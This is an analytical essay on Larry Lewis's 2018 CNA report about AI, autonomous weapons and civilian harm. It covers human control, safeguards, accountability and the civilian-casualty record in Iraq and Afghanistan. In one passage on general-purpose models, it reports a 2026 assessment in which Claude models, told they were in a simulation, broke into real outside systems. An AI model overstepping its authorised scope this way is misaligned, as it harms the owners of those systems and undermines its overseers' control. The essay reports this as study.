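# Larry Lewis's 2018 CNA report on AI, autonomy and civilian harm in war

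## What the report claims and recommends

*AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), by Larry Lewis, is a forty-page report on the dangers of artificial intelligence in war and ways to reduce them. Lewis wrote it under a US government contract at CNA, a not-for-profit American research organisation that analyses military operations and includes the Center for Naval Analyses. His central claim is that the most widely discussed dangers of military AI carry a low risk of killing civilians or friendly soldiers. He argues that the larger risks come from how militaries build, test, learn to use and assess these systems, and that armed forces and diplomats tend to neglect these risks.

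### The setting in 2018

In the summer of 2018, diplomats in Geneva and employees of Google were both arguing about military AI. The diplomats were debating autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. States had discussed them for four years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts arms thought to cause needless suffering or to strike civilians indiscriminately. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), delegates considered a binding treaty, a political declaration and further work on applying existing law, and also heard the view that no new legal measures were necessary.

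Lewis's report came out on 24 August, three days before the expert group's second session of the year. On 29 August the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 76 non-governmental organisations, told the session that it was working for a pre-emptive ban (*Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2018). In CNA's statement to the group the same day, Lewis said that states and other groups were "still talking past one another", according to his CNA staff page, *Larry Lewis*. The dispute was still unresolved after the treaty's November 2026 conference, where members agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, but the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate the binding ban that nearly 100 countries wanted (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

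The quarrel at Google concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to scan drone video and suggest whether an object is a person, a building or a vehicle. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and at least a dozen resigned. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that the head of Google's cloud business told staff in June that the contract would lapse in March 2019. Maven was AI targeting support, meaning software that helps find, identify or rank targets while people decide whether to strike, rather than an autonomous weapon. Lewis thought it ironic that diplomats focused mostly on autonomous weapons when AI targeting support was more mature. The US military was already using Maven in operations, but no system had yet met the conditions for senior review under Directive 3000.09,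 the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

Before writing the report, Lewis had spent years studying civilian deaths. He led "lessons learned" studies for the US Defense Department for a decade, and with Sarah Sewall he wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study for three senior American commanders, including Generals David Petraeus and Stanley McChrystal. He then advised the State Department on civilian harm. According to CNA's more recent biography, *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*, he drafted President Obama's 2016 executive order on civilian casualties in that post and sat on the US delegation to the Geneva talks. This history explains why he reasoned from files on strikes that had gone wrong, many of which he had analysed himself, while other participants reasoned from law or the nature of machines.

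### Coffee-cup lids

Lewis presents his thesis through a story about the oil company BP, taken from a *Harvard Business Review* article on risk management. When Tony Hayward became chief executive in 2007, he promised to put safety first. His new rules included keeping lids on coffee cups while walking and not texting while driving. Three years later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. A US commission blamed management failures that had left people unable to identify the risks they faced, let alone evaluate and deal with them. Lewis asks whether the governments and campaigners discussing AI in war are also focusing on minor risks and missing larger ones.

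Lewis considers four common fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for what these weapons do, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He does not call these fears spurious, and he values the ethical debate they provoke, but he rates the operational risk from them as low for two reasons. Some depend on general AI, which could reason across many kinds of problem but did not exist in 2018. The military applications he expected were narrow AI, built for specific tasks. Others, he says, overlook the procedures that surround the use of any weapon.

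The BP story illustrates misplaced effort well, but it cannot show that effort has been misplaced with military AI. The commission knew where BP's danger had been because the rig had already exploded. Lewis had no comparable record for AI, and he does not quantify either the familiar risks or the neglected ones. He bases his ranking on reasoning about technology and military procedure, and on an inference from accidents that mostly did not involve AI.

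He uses "risk" to mean bad results of operations, above all inadvertent engagements, which are attacks that unintentionally hit civilians or friendly forces. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the August talks, quotes a similar term, "unintended engagements," from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which aims to make them rarer and less harmful. *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018), a companion paper that Lewis wrote in March, describes the different ways such attacks happen. Collateral damage is harm to civilians or civilian objects from an attack on a real military target. In a misidentification, the attackers aim at civilians or friendly forces because they mistake them for a military target. Friendly fire, which Lewis calls fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.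 The difference between misidentification and collateral damage matters for AI because a tool that labels objects in a video can directly affect the first, while avoiding the second depends more on knowing who else is near the target.

### Human control beyond the trigger

Lewis thought it too narrow to rely on human control over the decision to fire, which many delegates in Geneva saw as the answer to the risks of autonomous weapons. According to a CNA news release (2018), he warned at a side event during the April talks that a human at the "trigger pull" would not remove the risk, because people make mistakes there too. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship*, an outside account of the same event, reports that he suggested broader human involvement may work better than a human decision at the final moment.

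The alternative he proposes starts from the targeting process: all the steps from a commander's guidance and intelligence work through planning and approval to the strike and its review. Merel Ekelhof, who spoke beside him in April, had argued for treating this whole process as a means of human control, in work that became Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. Lewis goes wider still and counts the institutions that prepare a force before any operation begins. Human control in his sense has three components:

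- **Operations** cover the commander's stated intent, planning, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force), the allocation of aircraft and sensors, and the decision to attack.
- **Institutional development** covers the buying and testing of equipment, and also doctrine, training and education.
- **Law and policy** surround both. The main body of law is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and includes the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take feasible precautions. Law fixes what a military can do, in Lewis's phrasing, and policy what it will do.

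The centre of Lewis's diagram is assessment, the systematic study of operations and incidents to find out why harm occurred and what would reduce it.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an army wants software that scans drone video and marks vehicles likely to be military trucks, while officers decide whether to strike. Before the army buys the software, lawyers check whether troops could lawfully use it where the army plans to, and policymakers decide how much weight a label may carry, including whether it can ever justify an attack without a second source. Because the tool is not itself a weapon, the plans and training around it need as much legal scrutiny as the software.

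In the next stage, institutional development, Lewis would have the army first ask whether it needs AI for this job or whether a human analyst or simpler automation would do. If it goes ahead, it must gather footage of the right vehicles in the right terrain, test the software, write down how units should use it, and train the people who will read its output. If the tests show that the tool often confuses farm lorries with army trucks after dark, commanders can adapt the operation instead of scrapping the tool. They can forbid night attacks based on the label alone, or have a drone watch the area for some days beforehand so that the army learns what normal traffic looks like. Lewis saw similar adjustments in Afghanistan, where they let people make difficult judgements away from the pressure of the moment.

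The last step in the cycle is assessment, in which analysts compare the tool's labels with what investigators later found on the ground. They may find a fault that testing missed, such as the tool also failing in dust. They then report it to the engineers, the trainers and whoever writes the rules of engagement.

Lewis and the Geneva process were closer on this matter than the coffee-cup comparison suggests, because both looked beyond the moment a weapon is used. In the report they adopted that August, the United Nations experts considered human contact with a weapon at stages from political direction before development, through testing, training and use, to "post-use assessment". They also affirmed that states should build risk assessment and mitigation into the design, testing and deployment of any weapon using the new technologies.

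### Fourteen safeguards

Lewis condenses his advice to militaries into a table of fourteen measures, arranged by component.

| Component | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Operations | Adjust operations to offset the risks of AI and to use its strengths |
| Institutional development: capabilities | Protect against reduced communication; provide a substitute for the missing human override; correct bias in training data; direct intelligence work towards the data that planned systems will need |
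| Institutional development: testing | Devise tests for systems that are unpredictable or that adapt |
| Institutional development: concepts of operation | Keep planned uses within each system's capabilities and limits |
| Institutional development: training | Teach operators correct use; build trust that matches the system, the setting and the purpose |
| Law and policy | Review weapons for compliance with IHL; review concepts, doctrine and training for the same purpose; maintain a policy on autonomous weapons; write a policy on other uses of AI in operations; resolve ethical and legal questions about collecting training data |

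Eight of the report's fourteen recommendations fall under institutional development and only one under operations, although the Afghan experience Lewis relies on largely involved changes to operations.

Representative training data is hard to get. A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples, so gaps or over-representation in those examples will distort its output. Militaries produce enormous amounts of data, but Lewis observes that they often don't record it or keep it for long, and that much of what they keep is in proprietary formats or PowerPoint slides. Someone may also have to label the data. Filling the gaps can mean using intelligence assets to collect training data, which raises questions about privacy and cost.

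AI systems are also hard to test with standard military methods, which suit systems that follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. When such a system passes a test, the result is good evidence of how it will behave later. An AI system can be a black box whose behaviour testers cannot fully predict from the cases they have tried. If it keeps learning after the test, the version in the field may differ from the version that passed. Lewis says that militaries must develop other testing methods but does not say which.

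The missing override concerns systems that act with no operator watching. Lewis says a system that receives conflicting information should alert a person who can resolve the conflict. The problem is harder when all the data agree but are wrong, because nothing prompts an alert. For this case he suggests procedures that draw on data from several systems, so that one can expose another's error, and he adds that militaries would have to revise their interface standards. The idea is sensible, but if the other systems share the same blind spot, they will confirm the mistake.

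Loss of communication makes this worse. Many operational problems begin as misunderstandings between units, and most do no harm because people keep talking and sort them out. There may be no time for that when a system is operating covertly or an enemy is jamming its signals. Lewis worries about escalation between states as well as mistaken attacks.

Lewis's most concrete recommendations concern trust. He wants operators to trust a system as much as its abilities in a particular setting justify, and no more, and he describes failures from both too little and too much trust. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some units left better equipment unused because they were unfamiliar with it, while others used unfamiliar equipment for purposes it did not suit. Overconfidence can be fatal, as when a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a US Navy jet in 2003. Practice before deployment had worked as a remedy,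 including training in what a system could not do. Lewis expects operators to need more practice with AI, over a wider range of scenarios, because a system that adapts is harder to get to know.

The table has no row for assessment, which is odd because assessment is at the centre of the framework and Lewis gives it a separate section. He expects AI to bring problems that nobody has anticipated, and names assessment as the way to find them. A defence ministry that used the table as a checklist could complete all fourteen items without checking whether they had worked.

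### The recommendations

The report closes with eight recommendations, three for countries considering military AI and five for the discussions that states hold at home and in international forums. Three ideas appear on both lists, so there are five distinct proposals, none of which mentions assessment.

Lewis's broadest recommendation is that militaries address the risks in operations, institutional development, and law and policy, and that international forums organise their talks under the same headings. Another concerns opacity, the danger that AI will make it harder to know why a force chose a target. Lewis compares this with signature strikes, attacks on people whose identities are unknown but whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants. In the body of the report he favours policies that exclude AI from such strikes, but he recommends only that national policies "consider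 and address" the risk.

The third shared proposal is to look for ways AI could make war less deadly for civilians. Lewis suggests software that catches misidentifications, monitors a target area for signs that an estimate of collateral damage has become too low, or helps planners spare power and water supplies. The remaining two proposals concern only the debate. He wants participants to discuss narrow and general AI separately, because the risks and timescales differ, and he wants inclusive debates in which people support their positions with reasons and evidence.

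Lewis addresses his recommendations to states in general, but his examples are mostly American. They include Directive 3000.09, Project Maven and the US acquisition system, which takes an average of 91 months to go from first analysis to first availability. Many of the measures read most naturally as advice to the Pentagon. A year later, *AI Safety* (Lewis 2019) set out an action plan with concrete first steps for the US Navy. In December 2019, in an article listed on his CNA staff page, Lewis complained that the Pentagon had done little to keep its promises on the safety risks specific to AI, or to use AI to make conflict safer.

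## Arguments from law, ethics and the state of the technology

### The forecast about general AI

Lewis first addressed the fear that AI will destroy the world. Elon Musk had warned of robots "capable of destroying mankind", and Stephen Hawking had said that AI could end the human race. Lewis replied that these warnings concerned general AI, which he considered distant and perhaps unachievable. He cited a 2016 Stanford panel that saw no imminent threat, and one researcher's estimate that general AI might take 50 to 250 years. His example of existing technology was AlphaGo, a Google program that had beaten human champions at Go but would have to learn from scratch if the size of the board changed.

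That forecast now looks wrong, since by late 2026 general-purpose models fitted Lewis's description of general AI. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem open since 1991, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects.

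Lewis also based his argument on the view that narrow systems lacked will and intent, and were therefore tools rather than independent actors on the battlefield. Whether today's models have intentions is disputed, but they can pursue a task in ways that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence to the contrary.

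This removes Lewis's stated reason for setting aside Musk's prediction, though it does not confirm the prediction. Musk had also argued, in a passage Lewis quotes, that rules written after the danger appears would come too late. A forecast that the danger is far off answers that argument only if the forecast is reliable. Lewis partly accepted Musk's point, since he thought it worthwhile to consider early what general AI would mean for the law.

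Lewis's failed forecast weakens other parts of his report more. His answer on accountability depends entirely on it, as does his claim that existing methods of military control will cover AI as they cover any other tool. General-purpose models also now run inside targeting software, where he had expected narrow AI. His answers on the Martens Clause and on telling civilians from combatants do not depend on the forecast.

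### The Martens Clause

The claim that autonomous weapons are already unlawful often starts from a passage in the Hague Convention of 1899. The Martens Clause, which later treaties repeat, covers situations that no treaty rule addresses. It leaves civilians and fighters under the protection of principles drawn from established custom, the laws of humanity and the public conscience. Its original purpose was to settle a dispute about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army, and its legal force remains contested. Lewis gives three readings:

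- The clause is a relic, redundant now that the laws of war are more complete.
- It guides interpretation: a method of war is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it.
- It is a source of law in its own right, so a weapon could be unlawful because it offends humanity or the public conscience.

The argument against autonomous weapons relies on the third reading. According to Lewis, the United States, Britain and Russia each hold one of the other two. He accepts the third for the sake of argument and still finds no prohibition. He argues that the weapons are too new for any custom against them to exist. He takes the laws of humanity to forbid harm beyond what a military advantage requires, and an autonomous weapon could respect that limit. The remaining consideration is the public conscience, for which Human Rights Watch had offered a June 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans as evidence. Of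 those with a view, 68% opposed fully autonomous weapons, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Among active-duty military personnel, 73% were opposed.

Lewis answers that polls cannot settle what the public conscience requires. Results vary with the wording of the question, and people get used to new technology, as they did to the telephone and the computer. Experts change their minds too, and may be loyal to countries that lead in the technology. Lewis follows the philosopher Robert Sparrow in seeing more value in open debate in which people give reasons. He adds that UN General Assembly resolutions, especially unanimous ones, might express the public conscience.

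He is persuasive about polls, but his narrow reading of "humanity" does not answer the argument campaigners now make. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) ties the clause to human dignity and argues that a machine violates dignity by the way it comes to kill, because it cannot value a life or feel compassion and it reduces people to data points. This objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake, so better sensors cannot remove it.

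Even some supporters of a ban think the dignity argument has weak foundations. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, finds it strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's tool, convention largely determines whether using it is disrespectful. Sparrow still thinks conventional respect matters enough to justify a ban. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think this objection will not last, because conventions change. They argue that only a romantic attachment to chivalry would make killing from a distance with artillery unacceptable today. They expect the aversion to robots to fade, as reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts did. If respect depends partly on convention, public attitudes matter to the ethics of these weapons, even if they are a poor guide to existing law.

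By Lewis's own test, governments' positions are better evidence than polls. Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty. It warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before the November 2026 conference, that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Support for a treaty is wide but not unanimous, and support for making a new law does not show that the weapons are already unlawful.

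Lewis's legal answer therefore holds. But his rating of the concern as a low operational risk does not address the objection based on dignity, which is to the manner of a killing and would apply even to a single death.

### Who answers for a mistake

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. As Simpson and Müller set out his argument, the designers are not responsible for the aircraft's choice, because they built it to learn and cannot predict what it will do. The commander is not responsible either, because he is like an officer whose subordinate disobeys, and the machine cannot be held responsible because nobody can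 punish it.

Andreas Matthias had named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. In his account, it arises whenever a system adapts to its surroundings so that people can no longer fully predict it. Sparrow's stricter version requires a system that acts for reasons, as a child does, but is not competent enough to bear the blame itself.

Lewis's reply answers Sparrow's version of the responsibility gap argument but not Matthias's. Lewis says that a gap could arise only if a general AI made decisions with broad autonomy. He argues that a narrow system cannot choose to commit a war crime, so armies should treat its errors like those of a cruise missile. Investigators work up the chain of command, and the decision-maker is responsible "if the fault could have been anticipated". But the black-box systems that Lewis worries about testing could have faults that nobody could have anticipated,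 even though they are not general AI, so his reply would have been incomplete even if his forecast had held.

Simpson and Müller offer a stronger defence, arguing that people who give a weapon to an agent they know to be unreliable are responsible for what it does. For example, Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for killings by the children he armed. Likewise, an adult who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is negligent. On this view, a commander can be responsible for a system's mistake without having foreseen it, as long as they foresaw that the system was liable to make mistakes of that kind.

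Simpson and Müller concede a smaller responsibility gap, however. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain conditions, and if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is to blame. An autonomous weapon would likewise have a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it is morally required to have. Some civilians might die even if everyone had met that standard, and Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Lewis draws on their work for his standard of acceptable risk, but he goes further than they do by stating flatly that no responsibility gap exists.

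Human Rights Watch argues that command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Under this doctrine, commanders answer for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. An operator cannot foresee what a black-box weapon will do, and punishing the weapon afterwards is meaningless. Victims would also struggle to sue the manufacturer, because American defence contractors are generally not found liable for harm their products cause. The doctrine matters less if the weapon counts as a munition, as Lewis insists, because commanders then answer for their own decision to launch it. A prosecutor would still have to show what the commander knew about the risk, which is harder when the weapon is opaque.

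The same difficulty arises with AI targeting support, even though a person approves each strike. Suppose software combines phone records, aerial images and past movements and marks a house as a weapons store. An analyst approves the strike without being able to see which data produced the label, and the house turns out to be a family home. Investigators can follow the chain of command to the analyst, who may not deserve the blame. Devitt (2022) argues that moral blame requires knowledge of the situation, the ability to intervene and the freedom to decide. Operators who cannot critically examine an AI's output do not know enough to be responsible for the result.

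Devitt illustrates the problem with a medical model meant to predict serious covid from scans. Sicker patients were more likely to have been scanned lying down, so the model learned to treat lying down as a sign of serious covid. A doctor who saw only the prediction would have had little chance of spotting the error. Devitt expects society to punish military operators anyway, while the people who build, deploy and maintain the systems largely escape punishment. She holds both military organisations and individuals morally responsible for civilian harm. Her view fits Lewis's emphasis on institutions better than his own search for a decision-maker does.

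An army can use the chain of command to identify someone to investigate. But this is a fair way to assign blame only if operators have the means and time to check the software's recommendations, and the army keeps enough information to reconstruct how the software reached them.

### Telling civilians from combatants

Lewis argues that whether a machine can distinguish civilians from combatants depends on the setting. An air-defence system can tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner by the way each moves. The same system might be unable to tell an insurgent without a uniform from a villager who keeps a gun for self-defence. Lewis would certify each system only for settings where it can make the distinction, and he expects legal review to catch any system that cannot make it in any setting.

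Sparrow, whom Lewis treats as an opponent, largely agrees with him here. Sparrow gives examples of how hard it can be to identify legitimate targets. A folded umbrella can resemble a rifle, men in many conflict zones carry weapons as a matter of honour, and a disused tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. Even a correctly identified soldier may be trying to surrender. Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, for the foreseeable future, but he accepts that these problems do not rule out narrower uses. Machine perception has improved since he wrote, which helps in telling an umbrella from a rifle but helps less in judging an armed villager, whose status may depend on facts that a camera doesn't record.

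Human Rights Watch doubts that machines will ever read human behaviour well enough. It cites a test of an AI model that an autonomous weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, and more data made it more confident that the wheelchair should be moving forwards.

According to Lewis, Sparrow requires a machine to be perfectly accurate because we expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis rejects this standard because soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen made mistakes that killed civilians. He instead adopts Simpson and Müller's standard that the machine must pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would.

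Simpson and Müller reach this standard by considering how risk is distributed as well as how many people die. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. The second policy leaves only 11 expected deaths, but it is objectionable because it endangers some people for the sake of others.

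Autonomous weapons protect one side's soldiers but seem to expose the other side's civilians to a new danger. Simpson and Müller reply that human soldiers already endanger those civilians. If a force that includes autonomous weapons poses a lower risk of unjust death to the civilians than an all-human force would, both groups are safer, though the soldiers gain more.

Simpson and Müller add a second condition, that *r*₂ must be as low as the technology allows. Lewis calls it "laudable and strategically wise" to aim higher than the minimum, but he doesn't require it. More people could die as a result, because an army could meet his standard with a system only slightly safer than its soldiers, even if it could build a much safer one.

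Lewis also compares one machine with one soldier, while Simpson and Müller compare whole forces. If each attack carried half the risk but the army made three times as many attacks, the total risk to civilians would rise by half. A weapon whose error rates differ between groups could also reduce total deaths while making one group less safe, which Simpson and Müller's argument is meant to rule out. Human Rights Watch cites research that found such differences in three commercial programs that infer gender. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for light-skinned men, but above 20% for darker-skinned women in one program and above 34% in the other two.

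Sparrow objects that any test based on outperforming humans is essentially consequentialist, meaning it judges an act by its results. Simpson and Müller partly avoid this objection by requiring that the policy be justifiable to each person at risk. But their standard still concerns risk, so it cannot satisfy someone who thinks being killed by a machine is wrong in itself.

None of these writers gives measurements of *r*₁ and *r*₂. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that target-recognition software could misidentify fewer people because stress, hunger and lack of sleep do not affect it. Uncrewed aircraft can also watch a target for longer. Deptula offers no comparison of error rates to support his argument. A useful comparison would have to be specific to a place and a task. *Reliability Standards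 for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest.

Lewis says one could argue that the law might sometimes require an army to use an autonomous system instead of a human crew. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. If an army had both options available, and its records showed that the autonomous system endangered fewer civilians in a certain kind of strike, sending the crew would mean passing up a feasible precaution. Lewis admits that the comparison would be difficult, but points out that analysts in Afghanistan sometimes worked out the risk to civilians from particular weapon platforms.

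The inference is reasonable, but if the records favoured the human crew, the same article would count against the machine. Human Rights Watch argues that AI targeting support has in some cases risked violating the duty of precaution. A duty to choose the safer of two available weapons also does not clearly oblige a state to develop a new one. Lewis's answer on discrimination is convincing for air defence and similar settings, but it remains a hypothesis for a war among civilians until someone measures the risks.

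### Slaughterbots and signature strikes

The film *Slaughterbots* shows small armed quadcopters hunting people down. Lewis argues that it does not justify a new treaty under international humanitarian law (IHL). He describes the film as showing a repressive regime killing its own civilians outside any armed conflict, where IHL does not apply. If the same attack took place in a war, IHL would already forbid it.

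The first half of this reply applies only to a treaty confined to war, and Human Rights Watch wants one that also covers policing. The second half is too broad, because a general rule against attacking civilians does not make a ban on a particular weapon pointless. States banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, although indiscriminate attacks were already unlawful.

Lewis does take seriously one danger from the film, that an attacker may use unclear standards to decide who counts as a target. He compares this with American signature strikes in Pakistan, which inadvertently hit noncombatants, including several hostages. Machine learning could make such decisions more opaque by finding patterns that nobody can explain in larger sets of data. Lewis thinks that using a black box to choose targets without independent verification may violate the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

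Human Rights Watch describes targeting tools that already work in a similar way. Some treat characteristics of known targets as signs that other people are targets too. Others rely on mobile-phone data, although cell-tower records cannot precisely locate a phone or identify with certainty who is carrying it.

This exception is hard to reconcile with Lewis's finding that the common concerns carry little risk. Failure to distinguish civilians is one of those concerns, and opacity is central to another, the lack of accountability. He could reply that he was rating the danger from a weapon that cannot recognise its target, whereas the danger in a signature strike comes from people who accept a pattern as enough reason to kill. That would fit his wider argument about how armies use technology, but it would also mean that the risk is low only where armies have adopted sound standards and checks,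 which he complains they tend to neglect.

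## Evidence from past civilian casualties and friendly fire

Lewis's emphasis on procedure comes from studies of American mistakes in Iraq and Afghanistan. AI played almost no part in those mistakes. His August 2018 report gives few figures from the studies; most of the numbers and detailed cases are in *Redefining Human Control*, CNA's March 2018 companion paper. A fuller account of the method appeared in 2022.

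### How the analysts worked

CNA analysts first used the method to study friendly fire. According to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), the analysts reconstructed incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq using investigation reports, digital records from combat systems, and press coverage. In one case, a pilot linked information about an enemy to the wrong location and hit both civilians and friendly troops. This suggested that the same kind of reconstruction could explain civilian casualties.

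The analysts next studied shootings at checkpoints and around convoys in Iraq, where US forces caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. They then studied Afghanistan, where US and international forces had begun tracking incidents in late 2008, originally to rebut outside allegations. The forces' spreadsheet listed the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of casualties. According to Lewis's August report, the analysts reviewed several hundred incidents and looked for the main causes within each type of operation, such as airstrikes, checkpoints, artillery fire and vehicle movements. They then recommended changes to tactics and guidance for each type, and repeated the analysis as the war changed.

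*Playing a blinder*, a post on geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, quotes Lewis on how earlier military reviews had failed: the force investigated each incident, changed its guidance, promised improvement and then made similar mistakes. He thought the Joint Civilian Casualty Study broke this cycle because it was independent and examined several years of incidents together. Investigators who examine only one strike can learn what went wrong in it, but not whether the same problem recurs elsewhere.

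### Mistaken targets

The March paper attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski explain that the US military had assumed civilians were dying because they were near real targets, so its remedies addressed collateral damage. More accurate bombs do not protect civilians whom the attackers have mistaken for the enemy.

One incident described in the March paper took place in Kunar province on 15 May 2011. American soldiers at a mountain observation post saw four people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The post had been attacked every day for the previous week, and an earlier attack had come from near that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one appeared to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. An hour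 later the district police reported that it had killed one girl and wounded four, aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

The paper cites Iraq in 2003, where friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%. This percentage depends heavily on a few events. At Nasiriyah, A-10 aircraft attacked a company of Marines for about 20 minutes after controllers told the pilots that no friendly forces were north of a bridge, and at least ten Marines died. Friendly fire later proved easier to reduce than civilian casualties, partly because allied units can share their positions and carry equipment that identifies them.

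In all these cases a person decided to attack, which supports Lewis's claim that a human at the trigger does not guarantee a good outcome. But these cases do not show that the human adds little, because casualty records leave out the attacks that people called off. Lewis and Ilachinski describe one such case, in which a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and suspected that they were laying a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children. Analysts would have to count cases like this too to measure the value of human judgement.

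### Drones and manned aircraft

The March paper reports that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, even though drones can watch a target for hours and carry small, precise weapons. Some defenders of drones called their strikes "surgical". A note restricts the tenfold figure to one period and setting, and the August report repeats the finding without the number. The figure comes from a study Lewis completed for the US military in 2013. The study covered mid-2010 to mid-2011, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), which noted that all but the executive summary remained classified.

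Lewis told Gregory that an "incident" means an engagement, or use of force against a target, that causes civilian casualties. The rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of engagements. The average number of casualties per incident was about the same for both kinds of aircraft. Because the number of engagements differed greatly, drones' higher rate does not mean they harmed more civilians in total.

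The invented figures below show how the calculation works and how a difference in missions can distort it.

| Invented figures | Manned aircraft | Drones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strikes in empty country | 950 | 50 |
| Incidents in empty country | 0 | 0 |
| Strikes in villages | 50 | 50 |
| Incidents in villages | 10 | 10 |
| All strikes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Incidents as a share of all strikes | 1% | 10% |

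The drones' overall rate is ten times that of the manned aircraft, but the two have the same rate in each setting. The whole gap arises because half of the drone strikes were in villages, compared with only a twentieth of the manned strikes. Different missions could also hide a real gap. If manned aircraft flew more of the emergency strikes for troops under fire, the overall rates would make drones look safer than they were. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that such rates depend on the place, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. Most of the 2013 study is classified, so outsiders cannot check how far it allowed for these differences.

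Lewis blames the way forces used drones, including a complicated chain of command and a failure to pass information between units. He adds that faith in the aircraft's precision "lulled" forces into inadequate targeting procedures. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* gives this some support. It found that strikes there were more likely to harm civilians than military drone strikes in Afghanistan. The type of aircraft can't explain that difference, but the two campaigns differed in many ways.

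Comparisons by other researchers also suggest that drone strikes are more likely to kill civilians than strikes by manned aircraft, but they are less informative. Using US government figures, the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 473 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed about 90 civilians, or 0.19 per strike. The figure for Iraq and Syria, where manned aircraft made almost all the strikes, was 0.009. Another analysis from the Council found drone strikes roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian. The first comparison is between different wars, so it cannot separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of the mission, whereas Lewis at least compared aircraft within the same war.

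### Uruzgan, 2010

Early on 21 February 2010, an American Special Forces team landed in western Uruzgan with Afghan soldiers and police, planning to search a village area after daybreak. While they waited, they received intelligence that enemy forces were about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed the attackers were in them.

The Predator followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the occupants could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team. By then a pickup truck had joined them. Image analysts at another site were watching the drone's video, but they had no direct link to the troops in Afghanistan and could only send their observations to the Predator crew. The crew passed on descriptions that often differed from the analysts' and were generally more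 aggressive. The analysts reported seeing children, but that report never reached the ground force, which had to decide whether to attack.

Helicopters fired Hellfire missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at individuals. The pilots stopped when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan usually meant women. They radioed that there might be civilian casualties. The March paper counts 23 casualties. Geographical Imaginations puts the number of dead at 15 to 21. It also reports that a military lawyer had joined the discussion late, and that the helicopters fired before anyone could carry out a plan to stop and check the vehicles.

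Lewis has good reason to treat this as a failure of the targeting process. Another person approving the final shot would have had the same incomplete information, while a direct line from the analysts to the ground commander might have prevented the attack. But the attack ended because of what the pilots saw, so human control at the last moment did limit the harm.

### The Patriot shootdown

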